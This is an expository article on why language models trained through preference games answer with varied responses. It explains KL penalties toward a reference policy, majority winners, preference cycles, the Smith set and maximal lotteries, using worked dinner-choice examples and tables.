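# Why Language Models Trained by Preference Games Give Varied Answers: the KL Penalty and Mixed Equilibria

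## Preference games and the penalty for leaving a reference policy

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, and it may reply differently each time it gets the same prompt. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text, then usually train it further on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually use these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to the choices and then train the language model to earn high scores. Newer methods use no scores and instead have the language model compete against another model for people's preference. Training then looks for the point at which neither model could do better by changing its own answers.

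A model trained by a preference game may still give varied answers, for either of two reasons. The game may have no single best answer, so that only a mixture of answers is unbeatable. Or the developers may have added a penalty for departing from the model they started with, and this penalty may preserve answers that the game alone would have eliminated. Telling which reason applies requires exact definitions of the game and the penalty.

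### Prompts, responses and policies

A *prompt* is the text that the model receives, including any earlier turns of a conversation, and a *response* is the complete text that it returns. A *policy*, written π, gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, where π(y) is the probability that the model returns the response y.

A language model builds a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, instead of storing a list of probabilities for whole responses. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities. For example, if the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.4, the two-token response has probability 0.2. Sampling token by token is therefore a way to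 draw from the distribution over responses, and it adds no variety beyond what that distribution already has. If one token has probability 1 at every step, the model returns the same response every time.

The definitions below treat each prompt separately and assume a finite list of possible responses. Treating prompts separately is a slight simplification, because a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt shifts its answers to others.

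### The game

A *preference model* is a function that takes two responses, y and y', and returns P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this probability as a fact about a population, but in training, a neural network has to estimate it from a limited set of comparisons. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to one, so P(y ≻ y) is one half.

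One response *beats* another when the probability is above one half. A response that beats every other is a *majority winner*, or in the language of voting theory a Condorcet winner. Preferences are *transitive* if y beats y'' whenever y beats y' and y' beats y''. They need not be. Suppose the prompt asks what to cook for eight guests, and the possible responses are curry, lasagne and stew. A third of people rank them curry, lasagne, stew; a third rank them lasagne, stew, curry; and a third rank them stew, curry, lasagne. Each person is perfectly consistent, but the population's win rates come out like this:

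| Row against column | Curry | Lasagne | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lasagne | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Stew | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A *preference cycle* is a chain of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, as when curry beats lasagne, lasagne beats stew, and stew beats curry. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use this pattern, the Condorcet paradox, to show that no reward model can assign scores that match all three comparisons.

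Policies can meet in the same way as responses. Draw y from π and y' from π', and ask a random person which is better. The probability that the response from π comes out ahead is the *win rate* of π against π':

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs of responses.

In the *preference game*, each of two players picks a policy and receives its win rate against the other. The two win rates add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set as the goal of training the policy with the best worst case:

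π* = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ].

In other words, each candidate π is scored by its win rate against the opponent that beats it most often, and the solution is the π with the highest score. A policy that always answers "curry" does worst against one that always answers "stew", with a win rate of 1/3. A policy that names each dish a third of the time has a win rate of 1/2 against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent can always use the same policy.

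When both players use a policy that solves this problem, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can raise its payoff by changing only its own policy. The rules are the same for both players, so there is always an equilibrium in which they use the same policy, and "the equilibrium" will mean that policy.

The dinner example works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger option in each pair usually wins instead of always winning. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock loses every round to one who always throws paper. Even if the player throws rock only half the time and the others a quarter each, an opponent who always throws paper scores 62.5%, counting a tie as half a win. Only throwing each a third of the time leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. This equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that it gives more than one option positive probability. If the game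 had a fourth throw, dynamite, that beat the other three, both players should throw it every time. The equilibrium would then be *pure*, meaning that it always gives one response. A majority winner in a preference game also makes the equilibrium pure, even if it wins each comparison by only 51 to 49.

### Measuring how random a policy is

"Mixed" is a low bar. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, define a mixed solution as one with more than one response of positive probability, and a policy that gives one answer 99 times in 100 clears that bar. *Entropy* grades what the definition lumps together:

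H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y),

with natural logarithms. It is zero for a policy that always gives one response and largest for one that gives all responses equally often. Its exponential, exp(H), is the *effective number of responses*. Three equally likely responses have an effective number of exactly 3. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has entropy 0.325 and an effective number of 1.38, while 0.99 and 0.01 come to 1.06, which for most purposes is one response.

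Published entropy figures often measure something other than the entropy of whole responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) averages next-token entropy over a response and points out that this differs from the entropy of whole responses, which is the sum of the token entropies. If responses run to 200 tokens and next-token entropy averages 0.1, the response entropy is 20 and the effective number of responses is about 485 million. Nearly all of those may be rewordings of a few answers. Small examples like the dinner question avoid this problem by listing only responses that differ in substance. Applying their lessons to a real model requires first deciding what counts as a different response.

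### The penalty

Developers who train on a preference game do not usually let the players choose freely. They fix a *reference policy*, written μ, most often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and charge each player for departing from it. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / μ(y) ).

Suppose μ gives each of two responses half the time, and a policy π gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of π from μ is the sum of 0.9 × log 1.8 = 0.529 and 0.1 × log 0.2 = −0.161, which is 0.368. The divergence would be 0 for a policy that stayed at half and half, and log 2, or 0.693, for one that always gave the first response. Swapping the policies changes the result, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Half and half measured against a reference of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.511. As Lambert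 explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is large when the new model often produces what the reference model rarely would. It is infinite if the new model ever gives a response that the reference model never gives.

The payoff with the *KL penalty* is

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π, μ) + τKL(π', μ).

The developer sets the strength τ. The subtracted term is the player's own penalty. The added term is the opponent's penalty, which keeps the two payoffs summing to one. Since no player controls the opponent's policy, each in effect maximizes its win rate minus its own penalty. The Nash equilibrium under this payoff is the *regularized equilibrium*, and for τ above zero there is always exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) calls it a quantal response equilibrium, a name from game theory for the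 same object. Setting τ = 0 gives the plain game, and a Nash equilibrium of that game is called an *unregularized equilibrium*.

The penalty can make it better to mix responses even when always giving one response would maximize the win rate. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7, μ gives each response half the time, and the opponent plays μ. A player who always gives A has a win rate of 0.60, and one who gives A with probability 0.9 has a win rate of 0.58, so always giving A is better without a penalty. With τ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069 for always giving A, which leaves 0.531, and 0.037 for the 0.9 policy, which leaves 0.543. The player therefore does better by giving B one time in ten than by never giving it.

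### Why developers add it

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing departures from the reference policy μ. The preference model may be more accurate on responses that μ would produce, and developers may need the trained policy to stay close to one they already know to be safe.

A preference model's accuracy depends on which responses it was trained to compare. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), by Ye and colleagues, describes the preference model as only locally accurate. Fine-tuning on comparisons between an initial model's responses makes it more accurate on similar responses, but it often does poorly on unfamiliar ones. Training a policy hard for a high win rate will tend to push it toward responses where the preference model is wrong. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same failure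 with reward models, where an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong. In Lambert's account, the symptoms include repeated text, abrupt switches of language and too many special characters.

Munos and colleagues also argue that preference models should depend less on their training data than reward models do. This does not make the penalty unnecessary, because the argument is about an ideal model with unlimited data. In practice training data is finite, and they concede that the estimates are then only as good as the number of nearby comparisons allows.

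A third motive is older and bears directly on variety. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts against a reward model with a KL penalty. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy near responses that the reward model had seen. The other was to act as an entropy bonus, so that the policy would keep exploring and not collapse to a single mode. The algebra behind this takes one line:

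−KL(π, μ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log μ(y).

Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), likewise describes the penalty as a reward for text that is likely under the reference policy plus a bonus for entropy. When μ spreads its probability evenly, the reward for likely text is the same whatever π does, so the penalty rewards only randomness. When μ nearly always gives one response, the penalty pulls the policy toward that response. The penalty therefore preserves the variety μ has but can't be relied on to create more.

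Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Much of that newer training uses programs to check whether an answer is correct, and these checks are much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. Omitting the penalty in such training fits the accuracy motive well.

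Both the game and the penalty existed before Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback. Voting theorists had studied the game's solution since the 1960s as maximal lotteries, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), by Wang, Liu and Jin, had already set out the same max-min problem as a theory of learning from preferences. Munos and colleagues turned the game into a method for training language models and added the penalty. They tried the method on summarization, with the supervised fine-tuned model as μ.

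### Two explanations for one set of answers

Suppose a developer trains a model this way, asks it the dinner question 300 times, and gets curry, lasagne and stew about 100 times each. Those counts don't show whether the variety comes from people's preferences or from the penalty for leaving μ. People's preferences may run in a cycle, and equal thirds may be the only policy that no opponent can beat. But the same counts would appear if curry comfortably beat both other dishes, μ named the three equally often, and τ was so large that training hardly changed the policy.

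A trained policy may be random because the game's equilibrium requires mixing or because the penalty holds the policy near μ, and both explanations have support in the literature. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without a majority winner the equilibrium has to mix even when τ = 0. Liu and colleagues go further and present the game as a way to preserve minority preferences with no explicit regularization. However, their analysis lets τ shrink to zero, and they acknowledge that the practical objective includes the penalty, which Stiennon and colleagues had valued as a guard against collapse. A developer who lowers τ to win more comparisons will lose variety that came from μ but keep any that came from a cycle in the preferences.

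## When the unpenalized equilibrium is one response and when it is a mixture

With τ at zero, the equilibrium depends only on the table of preference probabilities. Liu and colleagues proved that, if no two responses tie, the equilibrium is pure when there is a majority winner and mixed otherwise.

### The majority-winner theorem

The proof uses a simple test for equilibrium policies, which we call the one-half test. A policy π is an equilibrium policy exactly when no single response has a win rate above one half against it. If both players use π, each has a win rate of one half, because both draw from the same distribution. If one player switches to another policy, that player's win rate becomes an average of the win rates of the new policy's responses. The average can exceed one half only if at least one of those responses has a win rate above one half, so it is enough to check single responses.

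Two players could also be in equilibrium with different policies, π and π'. Either could copy the other and get a win rate of one half, so each must already have at least that. The two win rates add up to one, so each is exactly one half. The player facing π therefore has no reply that wins more than half the time, so π passes the test, and by the same argument so does π'.

Suppose no two different responses tie. Then the preference game has a pure equilibrium if and only if there is a majority winner. In that case, the only equilibrium is to always give the majority winner.

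If y\* is a majority winner, every other response has a win rate below one half against it, so the policy that always gives y\* passes the test. Conversely, suppose that always giving some response y\* is an equilibrium. By the test, every other response has a win rate of at most one half against y\*. Because there are no ties, these win rates are all below one half, so y\* is a majority winner.

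That leaves uniqueness. Suppose y\* is a majority winner and π is a policy that sometimes gives something else. A player who always gives y\* against π has the win rate

P(y\* ≻ π) = ½ π(y\*) + Σ π(y) P(y\* ≻ y), summed over all y other than y\*.

Every P(y\* ≻ y) in the sum is above one half, so the total is also above one half, and π fails the test. The gain from switching to y\* may be tiny, but any gain means π is not an equilibrium. For example, if y\* beats its only rival 51% of the time and π gives the rival one time in ten, switching to y\* raises the win rate from 0.5 to 0.501.

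The first half of the theorem comes from *Pure strategy equilibria in symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012). It showed that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium unless it is a "generalized rock-paper-scissors" game, in which every option loses to some other option. Subtracting one half from every win rate turns a preference game into a symmetric zero-sum game, so the result applies directly. Liu and colleagues credit the earlier paper and add the proof of uniqueness.

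Duersch and colleagues also point out that a symmetric game with only two options always has a pure equilibrium. If a prompt's only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the equilibrium is to give the more popular answer every time. Without ties, a mixed equilibrium needs at least three responses, because if a policy gave only two, the one that beats the other would win more than half the time against the policy.

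### Transitive preferences lead to one response

If preferences are transitive and there are no ties, a majority winner always exists. We can find it by starting from any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current response. This search never returns to an earlier response, because that would create a preference cycle, and transitivity would then imply that a response beats itself. Since the list of responses is finite, the search must stop at a response that nothing beats. Without ties, that response beats every other.

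It follows from this argument that a table with no majority winner must contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that it must contain a cycle of exactly three responses. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members, in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on until Z beats A. If Z beats B, leaving out A gives a shorter cycle. If B beats Z, then A, B and Z form a cycle of three. Either way, the original cycle was not the shortest. Checking the 1,140 possible groups of three is therefore enough to rule out cycles among 20 responses.

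The most important transitive case is the Bradley–Terry model, the formula by which standard reward models turn scores into preference probabilities. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))).

In any pair, the response with the higher score wins with probability above one half, so the response with the highest score is the majority winner. A score lead of 0.04 is enough to win 51% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in this model, the top response has a higher win rate than any other response against every possible opponent. Nash learning and reward-based training therefore have the same unpenalized solution here, which is to always give the top response.

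For other transitive preferences, the two methods may choose different responses, but each still chooses only one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank their favourite colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the game's equilibrium is always to answer "blue". Standard RLHF in effect counts the pairwise comparisons each colour wins across all five people. Red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so without a penalty standard RLHF always answers "red".

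Duersch and colleagues give another condition that leads to a pure equilibrium. If the responses can be ordered so that, against any fixed opponent, the win rate rises up to some point and then falls, at least one response loses to no other. Summaries that differ only in length might meet this condition, if people dislike both very short and very long ones. The game would then settle on one length, even if people disagreed about the ideal.

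It would be natural to expect the converse as well, that any cycle forces the equilibrium to mix. Liu and colleagues disprove this with a table of four responses:

| Row against column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁. But y₄ beats all three, by at most 53 to 47, and the only equilibrium is to give y₄ every time. So a cycle in people's preferences doesn't by itself show that the equilibrium is random. The cycle has to be at the top, with no response that beats all of its members.

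### What happens when responses tie

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) calls an option that beats or ties every rival a weak Condorcet winner. If ties are possible, always giving the same response is an equilibrium exactly when that response is a weak Condorcet winner. This follows directly from the one-half test, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) uses it in its proofs.

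However, a pure equilibrium may not be the only one. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and that "Paris" and "It's Paris" tie with each other and beat everything else. Against any mixture of the two, each wins half the time and every other response wins less. So always answering "Paris", always answering "It's Paris", and any split between them are all equilibria. With a thousand equally good wordings, the effective number of responses in equilibrium could be anything from 1 to 1,000. Win rates alone therefore don't determine whether the equilibrium is a single response or a mixture, but adding a KL penalty of any strength makes the equilibrium unique.

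Liu and colleagues defend the no-tie assumption by arguing that an odd number of people who each rank the responses strictly can't produce a tie, and that a more precise comparison can break any tie that does occur. This is reasonable for a choice between curry and lasagne, but less convincing for two wordings of one answer, between which most people may be indifferent. A trained preference model will rarely output exactly one half for two different texts, so it will usually turn such a tie into a very small lead, perhaps 50.1 to 49.9. The theorem then applies, and the equilibrium is to use the slightly favoured wording every time. A difference too small to mean anything can therefore determine whether the equilibrium includes both wordings.

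### The mixture for a cycle of three

Suppose there are three responses, with y₁ beating y₂, y₂ beating y₃, and y₃ beating y₁. Write the three leads over one half as

a = P(y₁ ≻ y₂) − ½, b = P(y₂ ≻ y₃) − ½, c = P(y₃ ≻ y₁) − ½,

all of them positive. Let the policy give the responses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The amounts by which the three responses' win rates against this policy exceed one half are

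- y₁: a p₂ − c p₃
- y₂: b p₃ − a p₁
- y₃: c p₁ − b p₂

The one-half test requires that none of these be positive. The equilibrium must also use all three responses. If p₁ were zero, the second line would force p₃ to be zero too. That would leave only y₂, which can't be an equilibrium on its own because y₁ beats it. The same argument rules out zero for p₂ and p₃.

Now weight the three lines by p₁, p₂ and p₃ and add them up. The total is zero, because a policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself. Three numbers that are never positive can have a weighted total of zero only if all of them are zero. So a p₂ = c p₃, b p₃ = a p₁ and c p₁ = b p₂, which gives

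p₁ = b / (a + b + c), p₂ = c / (a + b + c), p₃ = a / (a + b + c).

Each response's probability is proportional to the lead in the comparison between the other two. Only these values satisfy the equations, so the equilibrium is unique.

Suppose curry beats lasagne by 51 to 49, lasagne beats stew by 60 to 40, and stew beats curry by 90 to 10. The leads are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40, so the formula gives an equilibrium of 20% curry, 78% lasagne and 2% stew. Stew rarely appears even though it has by far the largest win, because if it appeared much more often, lasagne, which beats it, would win more than half the time against the mixture. The effective number of responses is 1.80, compared with 3 for equal thirds, so a cycle guarantees some randomness but not much.

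The equilibrium depends only on the ratios between the leads. If each of three responses in a cycle beats the next by 51 to 49, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. It gives the same probabilities if each wins by two to one.

In the four-response table above, only y₄ prevents a mixture. Without it, the remaining cycle has leads of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and the formula gives y₁ with probability 1/6, y₂ with probability 2/3 and y₃ with probability 1/6. y₄ has a win rate of 0.52 against that mixture. Adding this one slightly better response reduces the effective number of responses from 2.38 to 1.

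A gradual change in opinion can have an equally sudden effect. In the original dinner question, a third of people rank stew first, curry second and lasagne third. Suppose that some of them come to prefer curry to stew while everything else stays the same. The equilibrium changes as follows:

| Share of population that switches | Curry against stew | Curry | Lasagne | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
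| 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.150 | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| above 0.167 | above 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lasagne fades out first, even though nobody has changed their mind about it. Stew's share of the answers rises to nearly half. Then curry draws level with stew in their head-to-head vote, the cycle breaks, and stew disappears. If the whole third switches, curry beats each of the other dishes two to one. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) works through this final case with 900 voters and reaches the same solution, in which curry's counterpart has probability 1 although 300 of the voters rank it last.

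When curry and stew exactly tie, the equilibria are the policies that give curry at least half the time and stew otherwise. Lasagne still beats stew and loses to curry by equal amounts, so it would win more than half the time against a policy that gave stew more often than curry. All mixtures of two tied responses are equilibria only when neither response loses to any other, as with the two wordings of "Paris".

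### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues use a cycle of three responses to argue that the Nash equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward model does. Their example has three types of people, each with one firm preference. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, Type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and Type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. In every other comparison, people choose either response with probability one half. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and Types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

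To find how often y₂ beats y₁, count all of Type 1 and half of everyone else:

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = (1/3 − ε) + ½(2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2.

The same calculation gives 2/3 + ε/4 for y₁ against y₃ and for y₃ against y₂. When ε is zero, the preferences match the dinner table with different labels, and the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3. In general, the three leads are 1/6 − ε/2, 1/6 + ε/4 and 1/6 + ε/4, which sum to 1/2. By the three-cycle formula, the equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε, as Munos and colleagues report.

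With a reward model, by contrast, training without a penalty leads to y₁ every time when ε is slightly above zero, because y₁ gets the highest score, and to y₂ every time when ε is slightly below zero. Munos and colleagues count it in favour of the equilibrium that its probabilities change smoothly as ε passes through zero. They change smoothly only because the cycle is still intact there. The equilibrium can jump where a cycle breaks, as the dinner example shows. In this example, the cycle breaks at ε = 1/3, where Type 1 vanishes and y₁ and y₂ tie. The formula then gives each of them half the time, but always giving y₁ is also an equilibrium.

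The variety in the example comes from the cycle, and disagreement alone would not produce it. Suppose Type 3 instead preferred y₂ to y₃. There would still be three types in the same proportions, each with one firm opinion. But for any ε below 1/3, y₂ would beat both y₁ and y₃, and the equilibrium would be to always answer y₂.

Suppose that in the dinner question a third of people rank the dishes, from best to worst, curry, lasagne, stew; a third rank them lasagne, curry, stew; and a third rank them stew, lasagne, curry. Each dish is still the favourite of exactly a third of people. But lasagne is everyone's first or second choice and beats each of the other dishes by two to one, so in equilibrium the model always says "lasagne". With the original rankings, the model gave each dish a third of the time. Those rankings differ from these only in how people order the dishes below their favourite.

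Even when the preferences form a cycle, the response probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. Munos and colleagues note that each type has one response it prefers: y₂ for Type 1, y₁ for Type 2 and y₃ for Type 3. When ε is 0.2, Type 1 is 13% of the population, but the equilibrium gives its preferred response, y₂, 43% of the time. Type 3 is 43% of the population, but its preferred response, y₃, appears 13% of the time. In this example, the probability of y₃ always equals the share of Type 1, the one group with no opinion about y₃. The equilibrium looks fair at ε = 0 because each response's probability matches the share of the group that prefers it, but that match comes from the symmetry at ε = 0.

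### Which responses the equilibrium can use

With more than three responses, there is no formula as simple as the one above, but Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every equilibrium gives only responses from the Smith set. Voting theorists use this name for the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a majority winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the dinner cycle, it contains all three dishes.

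To see why, suppose that π sometimes gives a response from outside the group. A second policy could draw from π repeatedly until it gets a member of the group. (If π never gives a member, any member beats it outright.) When π's response is in the group, both policies' responses follow the same distribution, so the second policy's win rate against π is one half. When π's response is outside, the second policy's response beats it. The second policy's overall win rate is therefore above one half, so π is not an equilibrium policy.

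Being in the group does not guarantee a response any probability. Liu and colleagues give this example:

| Row against column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₄ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The four responses form a single cycle, since y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. All four therefore belong to the group. Yet the only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a third of the time each and never gives y₄. This is because, as the last two rows show, y₃ does exactly as well as y₄ against y₁ and y₂, and better against y₃ and y₄. The equilibrium includes y₁ but not y₄ even though two thirds of people prefer y₄ to y₁.

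Duersch and colleagues cite Kaplansky's 1945 result that a symmetric zero-sum game with an even number of options always has an equilibrium that leaves out at least one of them. So when a game with four responses has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium must leave out at least one response, whatever the exact numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest that a cycle through every response would give the equilibrium the potential to preserve preferences for each one. That is too hopeful when the number of responses is even. When it is odd, a response may still get as little as stew's 2%, or nothing.

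There may also be several mixed equilibria even when no two responses tie. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, while A beats C, B beats C, B beats D, C beats D and D beats A with probability 0.6 each. One equilibrium gives A, C and D a third of the time each. Another gives A and B a quarter of the time each and D half the time. All four responses have a win rate of one half against either policy. The no-tie condition guarantees a single equilibrium when there is a majority winner, but not in general. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* notes that a stronger condition, an odd number of voters with strict preferences, always guarantees a unique equilibrium. It also notes that the tables with more than one equilibrium make up a negligible share of all possible tables.

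### The same solution in voting theory

These uniqueness results come from the study of *maximal lotteries*, which is what voting theorists call the equilibria of the preference game. In an election, a maximal lottery uses the votes to assign each candidate a probability, and a random draw then picks the winner. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984 and studied them in more detail.

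The majority margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. If everyone has a preference, the margin is 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, so a win by 60 to 40 is a margin of 0.2. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. This is the one-half test again, since it means a win rate of at least one half against every other policy. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) defines maximal lotteries directly as equilibria of the preference game, with candidates in place of responses. For language models, Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery.

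They also describe the maximal lottery as spreading its probability over several options when people are divided. The majority-winner theorem sets a stricter condition than division. In the version of the dinner question where each dish had a third of the first choices, lasagne still won every time.

Fishburn's version was more general than the preference game because it let the designer transform the margins before solving the game, using any function that treats wins and losses symmetrically. One such function records only which side won. If the function never changes the winner of a comparison, the majority-winner theorem still holds, because the proof depends only on whether each probability is above or below one half. The choice among such functions therefore doesn't affect whether the equilibrium is random, but it can change the probabilities within a mixture. When only the winner of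 each comparison counts, all three margins in a cycle of three are equal, so the equilibrium for the dinner table changes from 20% curry, 78% lasagne and 2% stew to a third of each.

Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by copies, which Lanctot and colleagues value in a voting rule because near-duplicates then can't change the result. Suppose the list of dinner responses contains twenty wordings of "curry" that tie with one another and do equally well against lasagne and stew. In the original cycle, the twenty wordings together get one third of the probability, as the single answer did before. That third can be divided among them in any way.

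## How often preferences have no majority winner

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is mixed only when there is no majority winner, so the game can explain a model's varied answers only on prompts without one. Liu and colleagues argue, from a theorem about randomly generated preferences, that a majority winner is nearly always missing. Whether this result carries over to language models depends on whether real preferences fit the theorem's assumptions, and few measurements exist to check this.

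### The argument that winners are rare

The theorem assumes that m people each rank the same n responses. Each response has a positive weight λ that doesn't vary from person to person, and each person independently builds a ranking from the top down. The chance of picking a response next is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still unranked. Liu and colleagues call this the Luce model. If curry has weight 2 and lasagne and stew have weight 1 each, a person puts curry first with probability 1/2, and produces the ranking lasagne, curry, stew with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. When all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture.

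Suppose that m is fixed at three or more, and that the weights stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are. The chance that the m rankings produce a majority winner then falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three people, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−1) for any even number. Sauermann had proved the same rate in 2022 for odd m and equal weights, and the new theorem extends it to unequal ones. For three people with equal weights, the chance is close to 2.8/√n when n is large:

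| Number of responses | Chance of a majority winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

A rough calculation shows where the rate comes from. With three people, a response y is a majority winner only if no two of them prefer the same other response to y. Suppose each person places y about a fraction p of the way down the list. Any two people then both prefer about np² responses to y, and this number is below one only if p is at most about n^(−1/2). All three people rank y that high with probability p³, or n^(−3/2). Since any of the n responses could be the winner, the total chance is about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2). With m people, the same steps give p = n^(−1/⌈m/2⌉) and a total of n × p^m, which is the formula above. The full proof also covers people who rank y at very different heights, which introduces the logarithmic factors. Unequal weights within the limits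 change the result only by a constant factor.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance of at least one preference cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. With three people of equal weight, each can rank three responses in six ways, so there are 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. Twelve of these make a cycle, a chance of 1/18. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%. A cycle is therefore almost certain with 300 responses, but a majority winner still exists about 15% of the time. A cycle among worse responses doesn't prevent a winner, so the frequency of cycles overstates how often the equilibrium has to mix.

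Liu and colleagues conclude from the rarity of majority winners that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization, whereas fully optimized training on a reward model collapses to one response. They add that in larger groups the result holds even if some people, always fewer than half, rank the responses in any way.

### Testing the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the number of people stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues defend it by pointing out that developers hire a finite number of labelers, while a model can generate endless responses. But in the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. Preferences across the whole population from which the m people are drawn are therefore transitive,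 and the response with the largest weight is the majority winner. The cycles appear only because a small sample of people can disagree with the population.

For example, suppose one response has weight 2 and all the others have weight 1, so two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival. Among three people, a given rival has a 26% chance of beating it, and with thousands of rivals, some almost certainly will. Among 1,001 people, that chance is below 10^(−24), so the response would almost certainly win even against a million rivals. If the three people are a sample of the users a developer wants to please, the lack of a majority winner is a sampling error that more labelers would correct, and it is real only if those three are the only people whose preferences count.

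With exactly equal weights, more labelers would not produce a winner, because every pair of responses ties in the population. But every policy is then an equilibrium, including one that always gives the same response. Large populations can still have cycles. The dinner example has one however many people vote, because its three groups have different tastes. The Luce model gives everyone the same weights, so it can't be used to estimate how common such populations are.

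Limiting the weights also matters because it rules out a clearly best answer. In the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks a response first is its share of the total weight. If the heaviest response has 100 times the weight of the lightest, its share is at most about 1% with 10,000 responses, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. But for a question like "What is 17 times 23?", nearly everyone would rank the correct answer first, no matter how many wrong ones were listed. A response that more than half of people rank first beats every other response, even if the others form cycles. The model could represent such a question only if the correct answer's weight grew with n, and then the theorem would no longer apply. Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with prompts that ask for opinions, where a clear favourite is less likely.

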